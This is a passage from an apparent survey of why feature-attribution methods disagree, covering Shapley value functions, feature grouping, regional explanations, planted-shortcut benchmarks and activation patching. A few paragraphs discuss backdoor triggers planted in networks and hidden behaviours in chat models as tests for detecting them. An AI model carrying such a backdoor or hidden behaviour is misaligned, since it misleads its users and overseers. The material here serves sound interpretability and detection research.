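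Three specialists tried the display on weather data. All three agreed it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but two were unsure whether they understood why the model had made its prediction. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues left for future work the last step of their workflow, in which users correct the data or the model. There is therefore no evidence yet that following up these conflicts uncovers real faults more often than checking features at random.

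How informative a disagreement is depends on which methods disagree. For applicants' age, TreeSHAP and LIME gave positive scores to the youngest group and negative scores to several older ones, while KernelSHAP's scores were close to zero for all but the youngest. LIME may differ from the others for many reasons, but TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values for the same forest, so a gap between them comes either from too few samples or from different ways of filling in missing features. An analyst can test the first by running KernelSHAP with more samples, and the second by giving both methods the same rule for missing features.

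## The view that each method answers a different question

If TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP assign different values to an applicant's age only because they fill in missing features differently, neither is wrong about the forest. Some researchers think most conflicts between explanation methods are like this. On their view, two methods that use different baselines, remove features in different ways or use different neighbourhoods of the input compute different quantities, so their results can't contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share these choices, and that otherwise it "reflects the choices, not the model".

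### Five choices and a four-step check

Sarpong and Commey list five choices that fix what an attribution means. Most methods involve only some of them.

| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What counts as the model's output when some features are absent | SHAP methods |
| Reference, or baseline | What the method compares the input with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
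| Path | Which route leads from the baseline to the input | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, removing features |
| Conservation rule | Which total stays constant as scores pass back through the network's layers | DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation |

The value function is easy to overlook, because two programs can differ in it and both report "the Shapley value". Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two columns are always equal in the data, both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the rest. The input is (1, 1). One common rule fills in a missing feature with its value from a randomly chosen case, whatever the known features are. Under this rule, x₁ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ never changes it, so the scores are (0.5, 0). Another rule averages only over cases that match the known features.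 Knowing either feature then reveals the other, so the scores are (0.25, 0.25). Someone who asks whether the model uses x₂ needs the first pair of scores, while someone who asks what x₂ reveals about the output needs the second. Sarpong and Commey say that a researcher who gives a Shapley value without its value function has reported "an underdetermined quantity".

The choice of baseline can matter just as much. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to an average baseline could reverse the sign of most features' attributions, for the same model and input. Sarpong and Commey count this as a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the one correct attribution.

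Before anyone reports that two methods conflict, they propose a check:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or pixels.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget of samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in steps 1 to 3 matches.

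Many published conflicts end at step 2. For example, KernelSHAP uses a baseline and the plain gradient doesn't, so Sarpong and Commey think it would be strange if the two agreed.

The check is looser than the principle, though, because it leaves out the path. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients returned (1, 0) and the Shapley value was (0.5, 0.5). Both explain the same output with the same baseline and no approximation error, so they would pass steps 1 to 3 and their disagreement would count as substantive, whereas under the principle it reflects only the choice of path. Applied strictly, the principle would count very few disagreements as substantive, since two exact methods that make all the same choices will usually be the same method.

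### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give this view a mathematical form. They treat an explanation as a simple model g that imitates the real model f around the input x₀. The method picks the g that minimises

average over ξ ~ Z of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)

where ξ is a random alteration of x₀, the distribution Z defines the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f on the altered input. In all eight methods that they cover, g is linear and its weights are the scores.

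| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus random noise | Slopes |
| Gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | x₀ plus random noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | x₀ multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The same, with the number close to 1 | Slopes |
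| LIME | x₀ with features switched off, near copies weighted more | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | x₀ with features switched off, Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Removing one feature | x₀ with one feature switched off | Drop in output |

A linear g has the same slopes everywhere, and the number closest to a set of numbers, in average squared distance, is their mean. The best weights are therefore the average slopes of f over the neighbourhood, which explains the entries for the gradient methods. For SmoothGrad, the weights are the average gradient over noisy copies of the input. For Integrated Gradients, the slopes are taken with respect to the multiplier on each feature, which adds the factor xᵢ.

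Han and colleagues also checked the equivalence numerically. They trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy and explained 100 of its predictions with seven of the methods, once with standard software and once by minimising the formula above. The two sets of scores were very similar.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't fit the scheme. They change the rules for passing scores back through a network, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores, which couldn't happen if the scores approximated the function. Attention rollout is excluded for the same reason. Unsigned scores, such as the gradient length that put "eastwood" first, don't fit because they can't recover a negative weight.

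### The no-free-lunch theorem

From this account Han and colleagues derive a limit on every explanation. Let G be the set of simple models that an explanation may use, and let

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over all inputs x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

This is the worst-case error of the best simple model. It is zero if f itself belongs to G. Now take any explanation g\* whose error is at most ε throughout its own neighbourhood. The theorem states that x₀ has another neighbourhood in which the largest error of g\* is at least d(f, G). The proof is short:

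1. Search all possible inputs for the one where g\* has its largest error, and call it x_adv.
2. Define a new neighbourhood as the straight line from x₀ to x_adv, with every point on it equally likely.
3. The line contains x_adv, so the largest error of g\* on the line is its largest error anywhere.
4. Since g\* belongs to G, its largest error anywhere can't be smaller than d(f, G), which is the minimum over all members of G.

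For example, let f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1, let G be the set of straight lines, and measure error as the absolute difference. At x₀ = 1 the gradient gives the line 2x − 1, which is almost exact near 1. Its largest error is 1, at x = 0, where it gives −1 instead of 0. The best straight line for the whole range is x − 1/8, which is never off by more than 1/8. The theorem guarantees that the gradient's line has an error of at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1.

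Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood. The proof supports this conclusion, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the new neighbourhood may include inputs that could never occur, such as an applicant aged 300. The bound also concerns the largest error, whereas the methods minimise the average error, and g\* may do well on most of the line. So although the theorem rules out an explanation that is accurate everywhere, one explanation may still be more accurate than another for realistic applicants, which may be all that an auditor cares about.

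Han and colleagues tested the methods on the life-expectancy network by altering the features that each method ranked lowest, on the assumption that a good method's lowest-ranked features should hardly affect the output. Which methods did best depended largely on how the features were altered. When the researchers set them to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, single-feature removal, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

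They do offer one rule for choosing a method. If f is linear, the explanation should recover its weights wᵢ. With continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this, while the other five methods return wᵢxᵢ unless one modifies their loss. But many users want wᵢxᵢ, the feature's contribution to the output. Using the rule presupposes that the user is asking how the output would respond to a change, so it can't help decide which question to ask.

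### How methods divide an interaction

Interactions account for many of these differences. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂²

at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The slopes at the input are x₂² = 1 and 2x₁x₂ = 2. On the straight line from the baseline both features equal α, so the slopes are α² and 2α², and their averages are 1/3 and 2/3. The output is 0 unless both features are present.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Both as one group |
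|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Removing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restoring | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any function of two features is the sum of a constant, a part that depends only on x₁, a part that depends only on x₂, and a remainder that depends on both, called the interaction. Here, measured from the baseline, the first three are zero, so the whole output of 1 is interaction. Restoring one feature at a time leaves the interaction out, while removing one at a time credits all of it to each feature. The Shapley value splits it equally, and Integrated Gradients splits it according to the slopes along the path, which gives x₂ the larger share because of the square. Nothing in the model determines the right split. These four methods agree if the two features are treated as one group, because there is then nothing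 to split.

Laberge and Ahmad extend this result to any number of groups in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*. They prove that interactions between groups cause the disagreements among six methods: removal, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, ArchAttribute (which restores a group to the baseline) and RISE (which averages the output over many random masks). It is easy to see why these conflicts disappear when the groups don't interact. The model is then a sum,

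f(x) = constant + g₁(group 1) + g₂(group 2) + …

and switching group i from its baseline values to its actual values always adds gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x′), whatever the other groups are doing. Removal, restoration and every ordering in the Shapley average measure this same difference. Integrated Gradients gives it too, because completeness holds for each gᵢ separately. Laberge and Ahmad also prove that the resulting explanation is optimal on all the measures of faithfulness in their framework.

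Gradient times input isn't among the six, and the toy model shows why it couldn't be. Multiplying both features by α gives an output of α³, whose slope at α = 1 is 3. The same thing happens with f(x) = x³, which has only one feature and therefore no interactions, so merging features can't remove this kind of curvature. Of the four methods that disagreed about "eastwood", the theorem covers only LIME and Integrated Gradients.

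### Merging features, and what it costs

Laberge and Ahmad's algorithm, AGREED, finds suitable groups by starting with single columns of a table or small square patches of an image. It compares the score from removing each group with the score from restoring it. It then takes the group with the largest gap between the two scores, merges it with the group it interacts with most strongly, and repeats. In images, it merges only neighbouring patches.

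On synthetic tables, AGREED recovered the true groups. On marketing data, merging also brought SHAP closer to the other methods, although the search never used SHAP scores. It reduced conflicts between measures of faithfulness too. The effect was weaker for boosted trees, whose interactions can involve many features at once, than for a model limited mostly to pairwise interactions. On photographs, with three image classifiers, the adaptive patches produced less disagreement than a fixed grid or a standard segmentation method with the same average patch size.

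But a score for a group doesn't show which of its members mattered. Putting every feature in a single group makes all six methods agree perfectly, but the explanation then contains only the difference between the output and the baseline output. If an algorithm merges age with income, an auditor looking for age discrimination no longer has a separate score for age. Laberge and Ahmad leave this problem open, asking in their conference slides how to interpret a group's contribution.

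Partial merging can also shift credit between features. Zheng, Deng and Zhang point out that a group's attribution may differ from the sum of its members' attributions. With f = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ at (1, 1, 1) and a zero baseline, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. If x₁ and x₂ form a group, the group and x₃ each get 1/2, so the combined share of x₁ and x₂ falls from 2/3 to 1/2 even though the model hasn't changed. A company that chose its own groups could use this to make a sensitive feature look less important.

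Scoring features in groups may still be unavoidable for some models. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2023) studies neural networks that build their own attributions into each prediction. It proves a lower bound on the error of such networks when they score features one at a time, and shows that networks that score groups of features can reach zero error.

### Splitting the data into regions

Another way to reduce interactions is to keep the features separate and divide up the data. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs x₀ when x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ otherwise. Across the whole dataset, three common methods disagree strongly about how important x₁ is. On either side of x₁ = 0, the model's output is a single feature, and the methods agree. The paper's algorithm grows a decision tree to find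 such splits, and here it chose x₁ ≤ 0.02. Laberge and colleagues argue that the three methods are trustworthy only where they agree, since no interactions remain there. This is a better reason to value agreement than a majority vote, because it rests on a property of the model.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, extend the approach to conflicts that arise because features depend on each other. Their example is

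f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

where X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X₄ tends to be close to X₃. Averaged over the data, X₁ on its own has no effect, because X₂ keeps reversing its sign. A method that counts interactions in full gives X₁ a score of 3x₁x₂. Within the region X₂ = 1, both kinds of method give 3x₁, and within X₂ = −1 both give −3x₁. For X₄ the conflict comes from the value function. If a method fills in the other features without regard to X₄, the score is 2x₄. If it takes the dependence into account, it adds the value of X₃ that one would expect from knowing X₄. Splitting the data by X₃ removes that difference.

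Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals with three kinds of model. A tree three levels deep, with at most eight regions, left 3% to 4% of the original disagreement between feature effects that include interactions and effects that leave them out. It left 11% to 16% of the disagreement between effects that treat dependent features differently. Some of the regions made obvious sense, such as those separating working days, when rentals peak in the rush hours, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. Where effects vary smoothly, GRANITE may need many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read.

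Splitting the data also changes the comparison. Within the region X₂ = 1, every reference case has the same X₂, so filling in X₂ from those cases changes nothing and X₂ scores zero, even though it determines whether X₁ raises or lowers the output. If the algorithm split loan applicants by sex, sex would score zero in both regions even if the model treated men and women very differently. Laberge and colleagues recommend publishing the tree along with the regional scores, and in a case like this the tree would contain the more important finding.

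### Which question does the user have?

People usually use attribution methods to find out what mattered to a prediction, and developers offer all of these methods for that purpose. Few users choose one because they want to know the average slope along a line from zero. Sarpong and Commey's survey itself begins with a user who asks "which features mattered, and by how much?" The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed ran several methods on the same prediction and settled conflicts by habit or reputation, which they would not have needed to do if they had been asking a different question with each method.

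Saying that each method correctly computes its own quantity is also a weak defence, because a program that scored every word by its length would do so too. A method's defenders have to show that its quantity deserves the name "importance", and researchers don't agree on what that means. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas, one of the three researchers behind the no-free-lunch theorem, complains that thousands of papers on attribution and related topics have not led the field to a single definition or a gold-standard evaluation. Krishna and colleagues suggest that researchers might rethink explanation from scratch and build new methods on shared principles, which would make little sense if current methods only appeared to conflict.

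Defenders of the view can reply that the phrase "what mattered" is itself ambiguous. In the model x₁ × x₂², x₁ mattered completely in the sense that the output would have been 0 without it, but not at all in the sense that x₁ alone would have left the output at 0. The removal score measures the first sense, and the restoration score measures the second. Sarpong and Commey hold that the choice of method depends on the question the user means to ask. A rejected applicant who asks whether a past bankruptcy made the difference needs the removal score, with "no bankruptcy" as the baseline. An engineer who worries about small measurement errors needs the gradient.

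This reply works well for removal, restoration and the gradient, because each describes what happens after a particular change to the input. It works less well for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Switching one feature of x₁ × x₂² between its baseline value and its actual value changes the output by 1 if the other feature is present and by 0 if it is absent, never by a half or a third. These scores mainly suit someone who needs shares that add up to the total. The reply also can't justify a method whose results don't depend on what the model has learned. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a technique for highlighting parts of images, fails a check by Adebayo and colleagues that requires a map to change substantially when the network's weights are randomized. Impossibility theorems also show that no attribution method can have all the properties that users would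 reasonably want.

The view is easiest to abuse when the user picks the question after seeing the scores. A lender who wants x₁ to look unimportant could report the 0 from restoring it or the 1/3 from Integrated Gradients, and truthfully say that either score is correct for its own question. An auditor can guard against this by writing down the question, the baseline and how features will be removed before running any method.

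## The view that methods should be tested on planted shortcuts

Even if auditors write down their question in advance, the method they choose may not be able to answer it. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on names could choose LIME beforehand and still miss the reliance. Some researchers therefore want to test methods first. They train a model that has to use a feature they planted, see which methods rank that feature highest, and trust those methods on other models.

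People who define importance differently can still agree on a test that uses planted shortcuts. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) observes that LIME and SHAP would both plainly give bad explanations if they highlighted features the model ignores. Ordinary data doesn't allow this test, because nobody knows about the shortcuts a developer most wants to catch. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still recommend planted words, since the passages people mark as evidence can't show what the model relied on.

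### Planting a shortcut in text

Bastings and colleagues, who reported the "eastwood" disagreement, plant invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original texts. Call them A, B and C.

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | A means label 0, B means label 1 |
| Token in context | The same, but only if C is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | A before B means label 0, B before A means label 1 |

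The two-token rules imitate a shortcut that other researchers found in film reviews, where BERT models largely ignored the rest of the text if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". The "7" alone doesn't predict the label, and neither do the same tokens in another order.

The protocol then runs as follows:

1. Take a text from a real dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and set the label by the rule. Add enough of these texts to make the training data 20% larger.
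2. For the two-token rules, also put a single shortcut token into some ordinary texts and leave their labels alone, so that the token predicts nothing by itself.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the full shortcut.
5. Run each explanation method on the model trained on mixed data, and compare its top-ranked tokens with the planted ones.

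In step 4, the models trained on mixed data scored between 99.7% and 100%, so they had learned the rule. The models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Learning the rule lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

Bastings and colleagues use two measures. Precision at k is the share of the k planted tokens that a method puts in its top k, averaged over texts. Here k is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the other rules. Mean rank is how far down a method's ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. A method that ranks two planted tokens 1st and 30th has a precision of 0.5 and a rank of 30. One that ranks them 3rd and 4th has a precision of 0 but a rank of 4, which might be more useful to a reader willing to look past the top two tokens.

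### Which methods found the tokens

Bastings and colleagues used short sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text one token at a time. The table shows their precision figures averaged over the three datasets. Random scores would give a precision of 0.10 or less.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
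|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
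| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The length of the gradient is clearly the best method for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM. Earlier researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. Bastings and colleagues guess that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. LIME is the only method in the table that does reasonably well on both networks.

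The published averages suggest that gradient times input, despite its poor results on BERT, often singled out the planted token but gave it a negative score. Tokens are ranked from the most positive score to the most negative, so such a token comes last. In the short sentences with a single planted token, the method ranked that token first 29% of the time, and its mean rank was 17. In the other 71% of sentences, its average rank must have been about (17 − 0.29) / 0.71 = 23.5. That is at or near the bottom, because the sentences average about 20 tokens, or slightly more after BERT splits rarer words. A user who checked both ends of the list would have noticed the planted token.

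Settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of the gradient vector instead of taking its length cut precision on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.41. An earlier team that averaged this way found planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attributed to the averaging. On full reviews with a single planted token, the precision of Integrated Gradients on BERT ranged from 0.21 to 0.99, depending on the baseline and on whether it explained the raw score or the probability. Using 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 hardly helped. LIME needed more than 100 altered copies, and using 1,000 raised its precision on the toxic comments from 0.67 to 0.98. All these figures come from one training run per model, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

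### Planted features in images

Similar tests for images are older. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs into scenes such as bamboo forests, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, which is chance with ten classes, and slightly raised the scene network's. Nobody knows exactly how much a dog matters to the scene network, but it must matter less than it does to the object network. Yang and Kim therefore compare scores between networks and between images instead of looking for one correct score.

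Their three measures ranked the methods differently. Among methods that produce an image map, GradCAM, which scores regions of an image from a network's last convolutional layer, differed most between the two networks. The plain gradient differed little, but it and GradCAM were the least likely to score a pasted dog above the scenery it covered. For the remaining measure, the researchers adjusted a dog's pixels until adding the dog barely changed the network's output. Most of the other methods still highlighted the dog in over 80% of images. Methods that multiply by the input are prone to this error because a conspicuous object has large pixel values whether or not the network uses it.

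Zhou and colleagues object that in such designs the network doesn't have to use the feature in question. They retrained a network on an earlier dog-or-bird dataset in which the background always matched the label, and it did well on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together. A map that highlighted the animal could then be correct. Their remedy is to spoil the original features:

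1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original features now has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), or 50% if r = 0.5.
2. Alter the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image.
3. Measure what share of the total attribution, ignoring sign, falls in the region where an alteration could appear.

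The region has to include places where a watermark could have been but isn't, because the network may treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative label.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 to tell similar bird species apart. The planted feature was a watermark, blurring, dimming, a colour shift or noise. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct map should put nearly all its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods, putting an average of 69% there, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored 40%. The methods were better at detecting a watermark when its presence, rather than its absence, was the reason for the prediction.

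Attention weights did even worse. In beer reviews with random labels, Zhou and colleagues changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network reached 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. These made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their share of attention averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs. The network was an LSTM with one attention layer, so the result is evidence against treating raw attention as a measure of importance but doesn't test attention rollout.

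Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, took their planted feature from computer security. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger pattern to some training images and gives them a false label, and the finished network then assigns that label to any image with the trigger. The benchmark, BackX, replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with the same pixels from the clean image:

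repaired image = (1 − S) × triggered image + S × clean image

S is 1 for the top-ranked pixels and 0 elsewhere. If the false label disappears after a small repair, the method has found the trigger. The repair avoids blanking out parts of the picture, which would produce images unlike any in the training data.

Of the nine methods in the benchmark, those based on plain gradients often did best, while Integrated Gradients and related methods were more consistent across datasets. The gradient methods worked better when the signs of their scores were ignored, which fits the BERT results. Yang and colleagues left out LIME and SHAP because they considered them unreliable and computationally demanding. SHAP came first in Zhou and colleagues' test, so the two rankings can't be combined.

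### Larger language models

BERT has about 110 million parameters, far fewer than current chat models, and results on larger models give some reason to doubt that the ranking of methods found on BERT carries over. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024), Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues put the decisive feature in the prompt instead of the training data. Most of the worked examples in their prompts fit more than one rule, and only one shows which rule is right, so a good attribution should pick out that example. A simple method did best, and gradient-based methods generally became less useful as the models grew. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) returns to films, with actors' names as the planted feature, and introduces an attribution method based on attention heads. This method separated the names from other tokens better than the existing methods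 it was compared with.

More recent tests check attribution on a model's internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's activations as many separate features, few of them active at once. They compared pairs of sentences that differed only in an inserted or deleted piece of sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.792 at locating insertions and 0.520 at locating deletions. This resembles the trouble that image methods had with missing watermarks. *LLM Forensics* (2026) warns that attribution can also give a feature a high score because it helps write the final French output, even though changing that feature doesn't control the planted backdoor. Other researchers plant whole circuits in networks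 or hidden behaviours in chat models, which raises further problems.

### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

In all these tests the researchers know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, with a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background planted in one class. To check whether a network relied on the planted signal, they added the signal to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network "spurious" if more than 85% of these images moved to the class with the planted signal, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did.

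The table gives their results for hand X-rays with a tag. Each number measures how similar two maps look, from near 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
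| Normal network on tagged images, against the same map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious against normal network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network doesn't. On the dog photographs, the gradient's map was closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). Guided backpropagation matches the ideal map best, but its maps fail to change properly when someone randomizes the network's weights. A method can evidently match a planted feature well by drawing whatever stands out in the picture.

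Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Different groups saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or results from TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user supplies. A control group saw only predictions. Among people who weren't warned about planted signals, the median rating of the spurious network was 3 with any kind of explanation and 4 without one. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV group had a median as low as 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for unwarned users. That is fair if the aim is for people to reject the model, though the explanations did make them less confident in it.

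Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the maps contain more information than this suggests. They first show that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. On a toy task, they compared maps from spurious and normal networks on images without the planted signal. Ideal maps scored 0.991 and pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguishes ideal maps from noise.

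Their own test replaces the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could identify which kind had produced an explanation from the remaining 60. With Integrated Gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and 99% to 100% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. It beat chance even on images that had no planted signal and came from unaffected classes, in which people could see nothing wrong.

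This shows that an unsuspected shortcut leaves traces in the maps. But Cardozo and colleagues had to give their classifier explanations from 140 networks, already sorted into spurious and normal, with the same signal planted in every spurious one. An auditor has only one network and could build such a collection only after guessing what the shortcut might be. The classifier might also be detecting a side effect of training on altered images, which wouldn't tell the auditor what the network relies on. The two papers are compatible because an explanation can contain the information even if nobody can read it there.

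### What a high score leaves open

High accuracy shows that the model uses the planted feature, but not that it uses nothing else. Suppose a model's score is 10s + m, where s is 1 or −1 depending on the shortcut, and m, between −1 and 1, measures the tone of the review. The sign of the score always follows the shortcut, so accuracy is 100%, but tone still contributes up to an eleventh of the score. A method that gives "superb" a small positive attribution is then right. This doesn't lower the method's precision at k, since the planted token only has to rank above the rest. It does lower the method's result on Zhou and colleagues' measure, which counts all attribution outside the altered region as an error. Bastings and colleagues also tried texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. Tone is therefore unlikely to have helped the planted tokens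 rank highest, but this doesn't show that it had no effect.

The checks are weaker for two-token shortcuts. Every text in the synthetic test contains the complete shortcut, so a model that relied on A or B and ignored C would also score 100%. Step 2 of the protocol discourages this during training, but neither accuracy check would reveal it. If the LSTM had learned such a rule, the gradient's precision of 0.51 would reflect correct explanations that the test scores as half wrong. Other methods found both tokens more often, which suggests that the LSTM did use both. Removing C and running the model again would show whether its predictions depend on C.

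Real shortcuts also tend to share the work with legitimate features. A timestamp may predict cancer, and so does the tumour. Zhou and colleagues imitated this by raising r above 0.5, so that the birds themselves again predicted the labels. To say what the right attribution would then be, they turned to Shapley values. Let a(S) be the network's accuracy when only the features in S are available, M the planted features and O the original ones. The planted features get

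v(M) = ½ × [a(M) − a(none) + a(M and O) − a(O)]

For a nearly perfect network, a(M) and a(M and O) are both 1, a(none) is 0.5, and a(O) is at most r, so v(M) is at least ½ × (1.5 − r). The total credit is 0.5, so the planted features' share is at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r = 0.8. Only SHAP, and only with watermarks, clearly gave the planted region less credit as r rose. But a researcher who prefers another definition of importance could reject this target share, so the test no longer avoids the dispute about definitions once two features matter.

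The best method also depends on the shortcut, even within one network design and one dataset. For the LSTM on short review sentences, Integrated Gradients did best on the token in context (0.88) and gradient times input did best on the ordered pair (0.92). On full reviews, gradient times input found the single token every time but had a precision of only 0.35 on the token in context. To pick the right method, an auditor would need to know what kind of shortcut the model had learned, which is what the method was supposed to reveal. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first plant several likely shortcuts in a model of the same design and test their methods on those. This can at least rule out a method that misses them all.

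For "eastwood", the BERT results favour the gradient's length, which ranked the name first, as one would expect if the model had learned a one-word shortcut from it. But the 0.99 is the chance that a planted token comes first when there is one, not the chance that a token which comes first is a shortcut. Some token comes first in every sentence, including those where the model weighs all the words sensibly.

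## The view that interventions inside the model should decide

Tests on planted shortcuts show how a method performs on models built for the test, but an auditor usually has to explain some other model. Some researchers would settle conflicts by experimenting on the model being explained. Gradients and attention weights only suggest what caused the output, whereas activation patching measures a component's effect by changing its value and rerunning the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, call patching the gold standard and judge methods that need less compute by how closely they match it.

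Patching can also show which hidden unit an output came through, which methods based only on inputs and outputs can't. In the earlier network with a = min(x₁, 1), b = min(x₂, 1 − a) and output a + b, Integrated Gradients gave each feature 0.5 at (1, 1), although the whole output came through a. Patching can check this by starting from the input (0, 0), where a, b and the output are all 0. Setting a to 1, its value in the (1, 1) run, raises the output to 1. Setting b to its value in that run changes nothing, because that value is also 0.

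### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure with a question about landmarks:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the value stored in step 1.

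If the third run produces "Paris", the component matters for the answer. Usually the output only moves part of the way, so researchers need a scale. A common one is the logit difference, the raw score (or logit) of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The effect of the patch is then

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the effect is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

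The result depends on which two prompts are compared. Both prompts here are English sentences about where a landmark is, so a component that only handles English grammar will behave much the same in both runs and score near zero, even if the model couldn't answer without it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate the components that register the language.

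### Sufficient and necessary

The three runs above restore a clean activation in a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back while everything that doesn't depend on it stays corrupted. The reverse experiment puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean value was necessary to keep the answer.

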